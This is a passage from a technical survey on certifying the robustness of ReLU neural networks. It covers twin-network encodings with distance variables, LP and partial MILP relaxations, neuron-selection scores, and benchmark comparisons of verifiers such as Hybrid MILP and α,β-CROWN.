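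Passing on a more detailed set than a box can also reduce the loss at a cut. Krukowski and colleagues use affine arithmetic, which represents each value as a weighted sum of the original inputs and some error terms. This keeps track of shared inputs and is exact for linear layers, so it would give the correct width of 0.2 in the rotation example. But each unstable ReLU adds an error term. With lines of slope 0.5, the small network's bound is again 0.175, looser than the box's 0.15.

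The sets that affine arithmetic describes are called zonotopes. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) replace the boxes in Lagrangian decomposition with zonotopes, which turns the verification of a deep network into many problems about two-layer networks. These problems are still hard to solve exactly in general, so the method relaxes them too. Because a zonotope captures some of the dependence between neurons, the resulting bounds can be tighter than those from the ordinary LP. Jordan and colleagues report that their method also takes less time.

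## Bounding the difference between two runs of the network

Splitting and relaxation, as described so far, approximate a single run of the network. A global certificate has to compare two runs, because it limits the output change for every pair of permitted inputs at most δ apart. Wang and colleagues approximate the differences between the runs, neuron by neuron. Approximating each run separately and subtracting the results would lose most of the information that the runs are close.

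### Two copies in one program

The *Reluplex* paper proposed placing two copies of the network side by side. Write x, y for the values in the original run and x̂, ŷ for those in the perturbed run. The exact program is:

maximize x̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − x⁽ⁿ⁾, subject to

- x⁽⁰⁾ and x̂⁽⁰⁾ both lie in X
- each coordinate of x̂⁽⁰⁾ is within δ of the same coordinate of x⁽⁰⁾
- the weighted sums and ReLU constraints hold for x and y
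- the same constraints hold for x̂ and ŷ, with a separate set of 0/1 variables

Swapping the two inputs gives another permitted pair and reverses the sign of the difference. The largest decrease therefore equals the largest increase in magnitude, and one maximization bounds both.

If the program does not require both inputs to lie in X, the certificate is still sound, but it could fail because of an input that the network never receives. Athavale and colleagues consider an input between 0 and 1 with δ = 0.1. If the perturbed input only has to be within 0.1 of the original, it can be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1.

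For the small network with both inputs in [−1, 1]² and δ = 0.1, the optimum is 0.2, attained for example by the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4). All three neurons are unstable over the square, so the program has six 0/1 variables and 64 combinations, compared with three variables and eight combinations for a single run. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

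### Why separate copies forget that the inputs are close

Wang and colleagues call this formulation the basic twin-network encoding. It connects the copies only at the inputs and outputs, which causes no error if the solver finds the exact optimum but causes problems when the certifier approximates.

Suppose the method splits the small network after the hidden layer. Solving the first block gives a range of 0 to 1.5 for each hidden neuron's output in both runs. The second block then allows any pair of points within these ranges, including x̂1 = 1.5 and x̂2 = 0 in the perturbed run with x1 = x2 = 0 in the original run. The outputs then differ by 1.5, which is 7.5 times the exact bound. Neither hidden neuron can actually change by more than 0.15 between the runs, but the ranges don't include this constraint. Because δ doesn't appear in the second block, the bound would still be 1.5 if the two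 inputs were identical.

An LP over the whole network does keep the constraint on the inputs. Yet each copy has its own triangles, and the solver can choose a high point in a neuron's triangle for one run and a low point for the other. Over the whole input square, the interval range of all three pre-activations is [−1.5, 1.5], so every triangle has the top side x ≤ 0.5y + 0.75. The largest difference can be found by hand:

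1. The perturbed output should be as large as possible. The top sides for the first hidden neuron and the output neuron limit it to 0.25ŷ1 − 0.5x̂2 + 1.125. For a given â, the best choice is b̂ = 0.5â, which makes x̂2 zero and gives 0.3125â + 1.125.
2. The original output should be as small as possible. This means x1 = y1 and x2 = 0.5y2 + 0.75, so the output neuron's pre-activation is y1 − 0.5y2 − 0.75 = 1.25a − 0.75. As long as a is at most 0.6, this isn't positive and the output can be 0.
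3. Raising a above 0.6 would increase the original output four times as fast as the perturbed one. The best choice is therefore a = 0.6 and â = 0.7, which gives a difference of 0.3125 × 0.7 + 1.125 = 1.34375.

With b = b̂ = 0.35, the LP's solution compares with the real runs as follows.

| Value | Original run, real | Original run, LP | Perturbed run, real | Perturbed run, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
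| First hidden neuron | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.875 | 1.1875 |
| Second hidden neuron | 0.05 | 0.775 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0.725 | 0 | 0.875 | 1.34375 |

The real outputs differ by 0.15. Nearly all of the difference the LP allows comes from the triangles, so bringing the inputs closer together hardly reduces it. With δ = 0, the LP still allows a difference of 1.3125 between two runs on the same input. Using an LP to tighten the range of the output neuron's pre-activation lowers the bound for δ = 0.1 only to about 1.29.

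Wang and colleagues give a different result for this LP, an output difference between −2.85 and 1.5, and repeat it in a 2023 summary of their work. This can't be right, because by their own figures each run's relaxed output is between 0 and 1.44, so the two outputs can't differ by more than 1.44. The interval should also be symmetric, because the two runs have the same constraints. The correct interval is about −1.34 to 1.34, which is 6.7 times as wide as the exact one, not 10.9 times as they state. With the correct interval, the LP is slightly tighter than splitting the separate copies, whereas by their figures it is looser. The correction doesn't change their main conclusion, since their own method gives a much smaller bound than either.

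Researchers had already met this problem when comparing two different networks. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, wanted to prove that a compressed network gives nearly the same outputs as the original. They tested existing verifiers on proving that two identical networks agree on every input. ReluVal, which uses interval analysis and splits the input region, timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly couldn't prove it however long it ran. Athavale and colleagues illustrate the cause with a neuron that computes relu(p − q), where p and q lie between 0 and 1. Relaxing two copies separately gives each its own error term, so subtracting them yields a difference between −1 and 1 even when the inputs are identical, whereas tracking the difference directly gives exactly 0.

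### Adding distance variables

Wang and colleagues' interleaving twin-network encoding connects the two copies at every hidden neuron. It adds two distance variables for each one:

Δy = ŷ − y

Δx = x̂ − x = relu(y + Δy) − relu(y)

The program can then represent the perturbed run as the original run plus the distances. Since both copies have the same weights and biases, subtracting their weighted sums gives

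Δy⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ Δx⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾.

The biases cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point this out for a later version of the method in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*. For the pair (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), the input distances are 0.1 and −0.1. The hidden distances are Δy1 = 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 and Δy2 = −0.05 − 0.1 = −0.15. All the neurons are active in both runs, so the ReLUs leave these distances unchanged. The output distance is therefore 0.05 − (−0.15) = 0.2.

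The new variables let the certifier compute and store ranges for the distances. They do not change the result of the exact program, because the values in the two runs already determine them. When the certifier splits the network, it can pass on one box for the hidden neurons' values and another for their distances. In the small network, each hidden value in the original run lies between 0 and 1.5, and each hidden distance lies between −0.15 and 0.15. In the second block, x1 can therefore increase by at most 0.15 and x2 can decrease by at most 0.15, so the output changes by at most 0.3. The bound from splitting is now 1.5 times too loose instead of 7.5 times. The soundness proof for blocks still applies, with the boxes now containing the distances as well as the values for every permitted pair.

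### Relaxing the distance through a ReLU

The equation for Δy is linear, but the one for Δx contains two ReLUs and depends on y. For a neuron with y ≥ 0, it simplifies to Δx = max(−y, Δy), so the output changes by the same amount as the pre-activation until the neuron becomes inactive, and then stays at zero. For a neuron with y < 0, it simplifies to Δx = max(0, y + Δy), so the output stays at zero until Δy is large enough to make the neuron active.

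A simpler statement holds for every y. A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, and it never changes by more than its input does. So Δx always lies between 0 and Δy:

- if Δy ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy
- if Δy ≤ 0, then Δy ≤ Δx ≤ 0

Let l and u now be the limits on Δy instead of y, and suppose l < 0 < u. On a graph of Δx against Δy, the two cases form triangles that meet at the origin. One has corners (0, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u), and the other has corners (0, 0), (l, 0) and (l, l).

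A linear program needs a single convex region, so the relaxation encloses both triangles in the smallest one. This is a parallelogram-like shape whose upper side runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and whose lower side runs from (l, l) to (u, 0). The equations of these two lines give

l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δx ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l).

At Δy = l, the lower limit is l and the upper limit is 0. At Δy = u, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is u. These limits are exact, and any error lies strictly between these two values of Δy. Each of the four corners occurs for some value of y, so no tighter convex region would be valid for every y. For example, (u, 0) occurs when the neuron is inactive in both runs, and (u, u) occurs when it is active in both.

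If the range of Δy doesn't include zero, the certifier can extend it to zero and still use the formula. For example, if Δy lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the certifier sets l = 0 and gets 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy. The only error in these bounds comes from the uncertainty about y.

Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, had derived the same two lines for comparing two networks on one input. Their earlier tool, ReluDiff, often had to replace Δx with a fixed range, which discards the connection between Δx and Δy. The sloping lines keep part of that connection. One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers, which they compare with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers:

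| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately and subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping lines | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping lines and a variable for one hidden difference | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The variable in the last row lets part of the uncertainty about a hidden difference cancel when two later neurons both use that difference and their effects on the output have opposite signs. Paulsen and colleagues add such variables sparingly because each one slows their calculation. The LP of Wang and colleagues has a variable for every Δx in the block, so it allows these cancellations automatically.

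The two lines ignore the range of y, which can be used to tighten the limits. When a neuron is always active in the original run, Paulsen and colleagues tighten the lower limit to Δx ≥ Δy. When it is always active in the perturbed run, they tighten the upper limit to Δx ≤ Δy. For global robustness, both inputs come from the same region, so a neuron that is always active in one run is always active in the other, and the two limits give Δx = Δy. If the neuron is always inactive, Δx = 0.

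Suppose both inputs of the small network lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Every neuron is always active there, so the rules for stable neurons give the exact bound of 0.2. If instead a lies between −0.6 and −0.4 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, the first hidden neuron and the output neuron are always inactive, so the output can't change. Without these rules, the sloping lines would give the same bound in both regions as over the whole input square.

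### The small network with distance variables

Over the whole square with δ = 0.1, Δy1 and Δy2 each range from −0.15 to 0.15. With these limits, the relaxation becomes

0.5Δy − 0.075 ≤ Δx ≤ 0.5Δy + 0.075

for each hidden neuron. The output neuron's pre-activation changes by Δy3 = Δx1 − Δx2. Taking the upper limit for Δx1 and the lower limit for Δx2 gives

Δy3 ≤ 0.5(Δy1 − Δy2) + 0.15.

In terms of the inputs, Δy1 − Δy2 = 1.5Δa − 0.5Δb, which is at most 0.2. Therefore Δy3 is at most 0.25.

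The last step depends on the range the certifier uses for Δy3. Wang and colleagues use the interval range, [−0.3, 0.3], in their example. The upper line is then Δx3 ≤ 0.5Δy3 + 0.15, and the bound is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.275. But we already know from the calculation above that Δy3 is at most 0.25, and by symmetry it is at least −0.25. With this tighter range, the upper line is Δx3 ≤ 0.5Δy3 + 0.125, and the bound is 0.25. The output neuron no longer adds any error, for the same reason as in the local LP.

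| Method | Bound | Ratio to the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.2 | 1 |
| Separate copies, split into blocks | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Separate copies, LP | 1.34 | 6.7 |
| Distance variables, split into blocks | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Distance variables, LP with the interval range for Δy3 | 0.275 | 1.38 |
| Distance variables, LP with the tightened range | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The LP reaches 0.25 at Δa = 0.1 and Δb = −0.1, where Δy1 = 0.05 and Δy2 = −0.15. The second hidden neuron adds no error, because its Δx2 of −0.15 is possible in a real pair of runs. The whole gap between 0.25 and 0.2 comes from the first neuron, where the relaxation allows Δx1 = 0.1, although in a real pair of runs Δx1 can't exceed Δy1, which is 0.05.

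### Why the error depends on δ

The relaxation is least accurate at Δy = 0, where the true Δx is 0 but the lines allow any value up to −lu/(u − l) in either direction. The largest gap in the triangle for a single run has the same formula, but there l and u limit the neuron's value over the whole input region. In the distance relaxation, they limit how far that value can move when the input moves by at most δ. For y1 in the small network, the triangle's limits are −1.5 and 1.5, so its largest gap is 0.75. The distance limits are −0.15 and 0.15, so the largest error is 0.075.

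This advantage continues through all the layers. Halving δ halves the range of every input distance. The weighted sums have no constants, so the ranges of the first layer's Δy halve too. The corners of the relaxation move in proportion to l and u, so the ranges of Δx also halve, and the same argument applies to each later layer. So the final bound is a constant times δ, as long as the certifier uses the sloping lines at every neuron. The constant depends on the weights but not on the size of the input region, if the region is at least δ wide in every direction. In the small network, the constant is 2.5 with the tightened range, compared with 2 for the exact bound.

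By contrast, if the copies are relaxed separately and the input region is [−R, R]², the calculation above gives a bound of 1.3125R + 0.3125δ for small δ.

| Input region | δ | Exact bound | LP with distance variables | LP with separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1]² | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.344 |
| [−1, 1]² | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 1.316 |
| [−10, 10]² | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 13.156 |

With δ = 0.01, the bound from the separate copies is 66 times the exact one, while the bound from the distance variables is still only 1.25 times the exact one. Distance variables help most when perturbations are small and inputs come from a large region, as is usually the case for robustness certificates.

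For large perturbations, the separate copies can give the tighter bound. The LP for one run bounds the small network's output between 0 and 1.4375, so two outputs can't differ by more than 1.4375. The bound of 2.5δ is larger than this once δ exceeds 0.575. A certifier can compute both bounds and report the smaller one.

In a fully relaxed program, the ReLU constraints on the distances don't contain the values of the original run. Wang and colleagues' later tool uses this fact. It carries the sloping lines backward through the network, much as CROWN does for a single run, instead of solving linear programs, so the calculation can run on a graphics processor.

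### One-layer blocks and the absolute-weight formula

With blocks of only one layer, the bound reduces to a short formula. Suppose each distance Δx in one layer lies between −r and r, where r can differ between neurons. A neuron in the next layer multiplies these distances by its weights and adds them. The sum is largest when every distance has the sign that makes its contribution positive, so its limit is the sum of the values of r multiplied by the absolute weights. A ReLU can't enlarge a distance, so the same limit applies to the neuron's output. Repeating this from the input to the output gives

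ε ≤ δ · |W⁽ⁿ⁾| · … · |W⁽²⁾| · |W⁽¹⁾| · **1**,

where |W| is a weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value and **1** is a column of ones.

In the small network, the absolute weights into each hidden neuron add up to 1.5, and both weights into the output neuron have an absolute value of 1. The formula therefore gives 0.3, the same value as the interval argument at the beginning.

The sloping lines do not loosen this bound. Each one-layer block reaches its maximum at Δy = u, where the relaxed maximum equals the true one for an unstable neuron that can be active in both runs. All the looseness comes from the cuts, which let each distance take its worst value independently of the others. ReluDiff uses the same rule for weighted sums when it has only fixed ranges for the differences. It also adds a term for differences between the two networks' weights, which is zero when both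 runs use the same network.

The formula takes almost no time to compute but can become very loose in deep networks. Suppose every neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Each layer can multiply the bound by 10, so after four layers it can reach 10,000δ. With δ = 2/255, a change of two brightness levels in an ordinary image, this is about 78. The actual difference between two runs would be smaller because many of the positive and negative contributions would cancel.

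Longer blocks recover some of this cancellation, but the relaxation limits how much. For the small network, the LP's bound of 0.25 is exactly halfway between the absolute-weight bound of 0.3 and the bound of 0.2 found by treating every neuron as always active, which makes the network linear and lets the two effects of input b partly cancel. It is halfway because the limits on each hidden distance are symmetric, so the upper line is Δx ≤ 0.5Δy + 0.5u. Half of the bound comes from the linear calculation, and the other half comes from assuming the worst value for each neuron separately.

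The same averaging applies to any network with one hidden layer if the certifier uses the sloping lines at every hidden neuron and tightens the range at the output. Even if the linear calculation gave a bound of zero, the LP would return half of the absolute-weight bound. A tighter bound requires stable neurons or exact constraints for some of the unstable ones.

### The algorithm, layer by layer

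Wang and colleagues combine the distance variables with a sliding window and the LP relaxation. Their Algorithm 1 takes the network, the input region X, the perturbation bound δ, the window length W, and the number r of neurons to refine in each program.

1. Set the range of x⁽⁰⁾ to X and the range of every input distance Δx⁽⁰⁾ to [−δ, δ].
2. Start with layer i = 1 and set the block length to w = min(i, W).
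3. For each neuron in layer i, encode the w layers that end at its pre-activation, starting from the ranges of x⁽ⁱ⁻ʷ⁾ and Δx⁽ⁱ⁻ʷ⁾. Minimize and maximize y, then Δy.
4. Add the neuron's ReLU to the block, using the ranges just found to draw the triangle and the sloping lines. Minimize and maximize x, then Δx.
5. Move to the next layer and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the output layer is finished.
6. Report the larger of the absolute values at the two ends of the output distance's range.

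The published listing contains two errors. It assigns the input perturbation to Δx⁽ⁱ⁾ instead of Δx⁽⁰⁾, although i has no value at that point. It also uses max instead of min in w = max(i, W). With a window length of 2, max would require a two-layer block ending at layer 1, which has no layer before it. From layer 3 onward, the block would include all the preceding layers, so the network would never be split.

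Each neuron requires eight optimization problems, two for each of its four ranges, so the number of problems grows in proportion to the number of neurons. W limits how many layers each problem contains. The problems in step 4 depend on the results of step 3, and each layer's problems depend on the ranges from earlier layers inside its window. With r = 0, all the problems are linear programs. A positive r restores 0/1 variables for the neurons with the highest error scores.

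For the small network with W = 2 and r = 0, the algorithm finds these ranges:

| Layer | w | y | Δy | x | Δx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (both neurons) | 1 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.15, 0.15] | [0, 1.5] | [−0.15, 0.15] |
| 2 | 2 | [−1.5, 1.375] | [−0.25, 0.25] | [0, 1.375] | [−0.25, 0.25] |

The reported bound is 0.25. Wang and colleagues' worked example gives 0.275 because it uses the interval range for Δy3, whereas their algorithm tightens that range in step 3 before using it in step 4. With W = 1, the block for the output neuron would start from the hidden layer's boxes, and the algorithm would return 0.3.

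In a deeper network, the window slides forward as it does for a single run, but each block starts from boxes for both the values and the distances. The cuts still discard the connections between different neurons' distances, but the distance boxes limit how far apart the two runs can be.

When r = 0 and the certifier has no special rules for stable neurons, the ranges of x and y in the original run don't affect the sloping lines. The algorithm could skip computing these ranges, which is half of this work, and return the same bound. The ranges become useful when the certifier identifies a stable neuron or encodes an unstable one exactly, because whether a distance passes through a ReLU depends on the value of y.

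## Restoring a few integer variables

A partial MILP keeps the 0/1 variables for K chosen unstable neurons and uses only the triangle relaxation for the rest. With K = 0 it is the LP relaxation, and when K covers every unstable neuron it is the exact program. The bound is valid for any choice of neurons, for the same reason the LP bound is, and restoring another neuron's integer variable can't loosen it if the solver finishes.

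The choice of neurons to refine matters as much as their number. For inputs within 0.1 of (0, 0), the small network's LP allowed y3 = x1 − x2 to reach 0.1375. Refining the first hidden neuron lowers this to the exact maximum, 0.125, while refining the second leaves it unchanged.

### The cost of many small programs

Liao and colleagues go through the network layer by layer and use partial MILPs to find the range of every neuron. For each target neuron, they choose a new set of K earlier neurons to refine, then minimize and maximize the target's pre-activation. They use the resulting ranges in the constraints for later layers.

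K integer variables have 2ᴷ combinations of 0s and 1s, and fixing any one combination leaves a linear program (LP). A network of N neurons therefore requires about N · 2ᴷ LPs in the worst case, ignoring a small constant factor that arises because each neuron needs two problems and branch and bound also solves LPs with only some of the integer variables fixed. A single program with an integer variable for every neuron could require 2ᴺ. For N = 500 and K = 20, the totals are about 5 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Refining one more neuron in every program doubles the first total. Doubling the number of neurons also doubles it, and makes each LP larger.

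Solvers usually rule out most combinations early. Liao and colleagues timed the third layer of a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons:

| Refined neurons per program | Seconds | Average width of range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.761 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.371 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.146 |
| 24 | 70.8 | 1.077 |
| 29 | 373.1 | 1.001 |
| 116 (the maximum) | 3,300 | 0.895 |

Going from 10 to 20 refined neurons less than doubled the time, although the number of combinations grew by a factor of 1,024. The time rose steeply beyond about 24 refined neurons. With about 24, the partial MILP achieved 79% of the possible narrowing in 2% of the time the full version took.

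For a global certificate, a fully refined neuron needs one 0/1 variable in each run. The worst case is then 4ᴷ combinations per program.

### Choosing by range or by gap

Huang and colleagues use the simplest selection rule. In fully connected layers, their tool LayR ranks each neuron by the width of its range times its weight in the next layer, divided by the number of segments it already has. In convolutional layers, LayR leaves out the weight. Liao and colleagues' version for ReLUs ranks each neuron by |w|(u − l), where w is the weight from the neuron to the target and u − l is the width of the neuron's range. It considers only neurons in the layer directly before the target.

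A wide range doesn't always mean a large relaxation error. A neuron with the range [−0.1, 10] has a width of 10.1, but its triangle relaxation is at most 0.099 above the ReLU. With the range [−1, 1], the width is 2 and the largest gap is 0.5. If the two neurons have equal weights, the rule picks the first, even though its largest gap is smaller. The rule also ignores the sign of the weight, which matters because neurons with negative weights add no error when the LP maximizes the target.

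Wang and colleagues instead score each neuron by the greatest vertical distance between the upper and lower limits of its relaxation. For a single value this is the triangle's largest gap, −lu/(u − l). For a distance variable, where l and u limit Δy, subtracting the lower sloping line from the upper one gives

[(u + l)Δy − 2lu]/(u − l).

This expression is linear in Δy, so it is largest at one end of the range. It equals −l at Δy = l and u at Δy = u, so the score is the larger of −l and u. The program then refines the r neurons with the highest scores.

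These scores measure each relaxation in isolation and ignore its effect on the target. Consider the global problem for the small network over the whole input square, with δ = 0.1. In the program that bounds Δy3, both hidden neurons score 0.75 for their values and 0.15 for their distances. If the certifier refines only the first, Δx1 can't exceed Δy1 when Δy1 is positive, so

Δy3 ≤ Δy1 − 0.5Δy2 + 0.075 = 1.25Δa + 0.075 ≤ 0.2.

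When Δy1 is negative, Δy3 is at most 0.1375. The bound is therefore 0.2, which is exact. Refining only the second neuron leaves the bound at 0.25. With r = 1, refinement removes either all of the error or none of it, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

### Scores borrowed from branch and bound

Branch and bound involves a similar choice of which neuron to split next. Liao and colleagues adapt two scoring rules used for that choice. BaB-SR comes from the 2019 paper by Bunel and colleagues on branch and bound, and filtered smart branching (FSB) comes from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). FSB normally uses quick scores to shortlist candidates in each layer before selecting one split, but Liao and colleagues use only the quick scores.

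Both rules work backward from the target. In the layer just before the target, a neuron's influence is the weight connecting it to the target. For earlier neurons, the rules multiply the weights along the way, along with the slope u/(u − l) of each unstable ReLU they pass. In a network without biases, the score for a maximization is the neuron's largest gap times its influence, or zero if the influence is negative. Biases add a correction, which the two rules calculate differently.

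This handles negative weights correctly and can compare neurons in different layers, but it assumes that the LP uses the whole of each gap and that later ReLUs always pass on changes at their average slope. Liao and colleagues show that the score can therefore be too high or too low, using a chain of two neurons that each have a range of [−1, 1]. If both weights in the chain are −1, the first neuron's score is 0.25. The actual gain from refining it is zero if the second neuron is well below zero in the LP's solution, and 0.5 if the second is well above zero and the first neuron's pre-activation is 0.

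### A score based on the LP's solution

Liao and colleagues' own rule, solution-aware scoring (SAS), first solves the LP relaxation for the target. It then checks how far the LP's solution departs from the real ReLU at each neuron. For a maximization, a neuron in the layer before the target has the score

w · (x − relu(y)),

where w is its weight and x and y are its values in the solution.

In the small network around (0, 0), the LP for y3 has its maximum at a = 0.1, b = 0.05. There y1 = 0.125 but x1 = 0.1375, so the first neuron scores 1 × (0.1375 − 0.125) = 0.0125. For the second neuron, y2 and x2 are both zero, so its score is zero. The rules compare as follows:

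| Rule | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Range times absolute weight | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Largest gap | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Branching score | 0.075 | 0 |
| Solution-aware score | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Actual reduction in the bound | 0.0125 | 0 |

The solution-aware score of a neuron in this layer is an upper bound on the gain from refining it. Suppose we replace the neuron's x in the LP's solution with relu(y) and leave all the earlier values unchanged. The neuron is now exact, so the new values satisfy every constraint of the program that refines only this neuron. The replacement lowers the target by exactly the score, so the refined program's maximum is at least the LP's maximum minus the score. If the score is zero, refining this neuron alone can't lower the maximum.

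Replacing several neurons' values in the same layer shows that their joint gain is at most the sum of their scores. But the scores can overstate the gain. In the earlier example, s = x1 + x2 − 0.5(y1 + y2), the LP bound of 0.15 is reached at a = b = 0, where each neuron has a score of 0.075. Refining either neuron alone leaves the bound at 0.15, because both neurons still contribute 0.075 each at one of the corners. Refining both lowers the bound to 0.1.

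For a neuron two layers before the target, SAS corrects the neuron's output and propagates the change through the next layer. If a neuron in that next layer has a positive weight to the target, it lies on the top side of its triangle, so the score multiplies the change by u/(u − l). If its weight is negative, it lies on the ReLU, so the score applies the ReLU exactly. This avoids the branching score's error in the chain with two negative weights.

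Liao and colleagues state that this extended score is also never less than the gain, but they don't check in their proof that the changed pre-activations stay between l and u. The pre-activations can leave that range if an earlier partial MILP has made it narrower than the relaxed values alone would, so the guarantee is certain only when they stay inside. A misleading score would affect only the choice of neurons, so the final bound would still be valid.

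### Comparing the rules and the full program

Liao and colleagues compared the rules on CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional object classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, by computing the ranges of the neurons in its fourth layer for one image. SAS needed 4 refined neurons per program to reach the average width that the Huang rule reached with 24, hence their figure of six times fewer integer variables. SAS needed 10 to reach the width that the FSB score reached with 22, and on a second image FSB needed about three times as many as SAS. They report similar patterns for other images. Part of the advantage over the Huang rule comes from SAS's ability to choose neurons in more than one layer.

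They also tested the alternative of giving the solver every integer variable and stopping it at a time limit. On one layer of a small digit classifier, both methods started from the same ranges for earlier layers:

| Method | Seconds | Average width of range |
|---|---|---|
| Partial MILP, 1 refined neuron | 14 | 3.233 |
| Partial MILP, 6 refined neurons | 20.9 | 2.799 |
| Partial MILP, 8 refined neurons | 26.6 | 2.695 |
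| Full MILP, stopped early | 21.1 | 3.348 |
| Full MILP, stopped early | 406.7 | 2.800 |
| Full MILP, stopped early | 606.1 | 2.737 |

When each ran for about 21 seconds, the partial MILP gave a range 16% narrower than the full MILP, which needed 19 times as long to match it. The full MILP would eventually give the tighter bound, but until then most of its integer variables enlarge the search without improving the proven bound. On the output layer of CNN-B-Adv, SAS was also more than ten times faster than the full MILP and more precise, for time limits of up to 2,000 seconds.

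Liao and colleagues also tested whether the work on hidden layers is worthwhile. They computed ranges for the third layer of the 5 × 100 digit classifier twice, once with second-layer ranges from plain LPs and once with ranges from partial MILPs. The tighter second-layer ranges from the partial MILPs led to much tighter ranges in the third layer. Refining more neurons in the third layer's programs can't fully replace tightening the second layer, because the neurons that remain relaxed still have the larger triangles that result from the LP ranges. This supports solving many small programs rather than a few large ones for the outputs alone.

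A score that works well for selecting neurons can work poorly for ordering the search. With 50 neurons selected by SAS, splitting them in order of their SAS scores took 759 seconds, compared with 253 seconds in order of their FSB scores. SAS scores are based on the LP's first solution, which changes once the solver fixes some variables.

### Results on complete verification questions

Liao and colleagues' verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 on larger networks. If this neither certifies an image nor finds a misclassification, the verifier solves partial MILPs. In fully connected networks, interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer. Each partial MILP for the second layer refines 48 neurons, and this number falls with depth to as few as 1 so that each layer takes about the same time. Each partial MILP for the output refines at least 14. For CNN-B-Adv, each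 one refines 200 neurons for the second layer and 45 to 300 for the output.

The tests used the first 100 images for each network, so one percentage point is one image. The table shows the percentage of images left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets. "5 × 100" means five layers of 100 neurons. Refined β-CROWN tightens the ranges of early neurons with full MILPs before it starts branch and bound.

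| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 30 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 500 | 57 (6.9 s) | 55 (18.9 s) | 50 (1,026 s) | 13 (92 s) | 13 (46 s) |
| Digits, 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 50 (6.5 s) | 47 (17 s) | 46 (930 s) | 9 (80 s) | 8 (71 s) |
| Digits, 8 × 100 | 800 | 63 (7.2 s) | 58 (20 s) | 58 (1,163 s) | 21 (102 s) | 15 (61 s) |
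| Digits, 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 56 (6.8 s) | 55 (18 s) | 54 (1,083 s) | 16 (83 s) | 8 (78 s) |
| Digits, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 53 (6.4 s) | 51 (16 s) | 50 (1,002 s) | – | 10 (402 s) |
| Objects, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 28 (4.3 s) | 22 (8.7 s) | 20 (373 s) | – | 11 (417 s) |
| Objects, ResNet | 107,496 | 0 (2 s) | 0 (2 s) | 0 (2 s) | – | 0 (2 s) |

On the first six networks, Hybrid MILP left 8–15% of images undecided, with average times of 46 to 417 seconds. α,β-CROWN with the longest time limit left 20–58% undecided. Another table in the paper lists α,β-CROWN's time with that limit on the 8 × 100 network as 930 seconds instead of 1,163, which makes little difference to the comparison.

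Full MILP did much worse than Hybrid MILP. On the 5 × 100 network, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, it verified 40% of images and took 6,100 seconds on average. Marabou verified 28% in an average of 6,200 seconds, and nnenum, another complete verifier, verified 49% in 4,995 seconds. Attacks showed that at most 90% of images could be robust. Hybrid MILP left 13% undecided, so it verified 77%.

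Refined β-CROWN is a stronger baseline than plain α,β-CROWN. On the two five-layer networks, it left at most one more image undecided than Hybrid MILP, so most of the improvement over plain α,β-CROWN there comes from tight ranges for hidden neurons, which full MILPs can also supply. Choosing a few neurons carefully halved Hybrid MILP's time on the smallest network and let it settle 6 to 8 more images on the eight-layer networks. Refined β-CROWN could not handle the 6 × 500 network or CNN-B-Adv.

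### Whether faster branch and bound is enough

One objection is that branch and bound on graphics processors, the method used by the 2026 competition winner, α,β-CROWN, has made partial MILP unnecessary. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition limits the total time for a benchmark's questions to six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 questions. A graphics processor makes the search extremely fast when the verifier can discard most branches early. For example, α,β-CROWN settled every image in about two seconds for ResNet, the largest network in the table. ResNet's developers trained it to be easy to certify, but it classifies only 29% of images correctly.

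The 5 × 100 network has less than 1% as many ReLUs, but α,β-CROWN left half of its images undecided. Raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds settled at most five more images on any of the networks. A faster processor would have much the same effect as more time, so it would help little. For one image on the 6 × 500 network, α,β-CROWN certified perturbations only up to 0.0467, even with 10,000 seconds. Partial MILP certified up to about 0.105, and attacks succeeded at about 0.11. The paper prints the 0.105 figure as 1.054, which must be a misprint because attacks succeed at far smaller perturbations.

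Better algorithms for branch and bound have weakened the case for partial MILP on some networks. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, observe that branch-and-bound tools usually compute the ranges of hidden neurons once and reuse them, because updating them for every subproblem takes too long. Their method turns each split into a linear constraint on the input and uses it to narrow the ranges of selected neurons. In their test, one round of updates took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for an LP solver limited to ten iterations.

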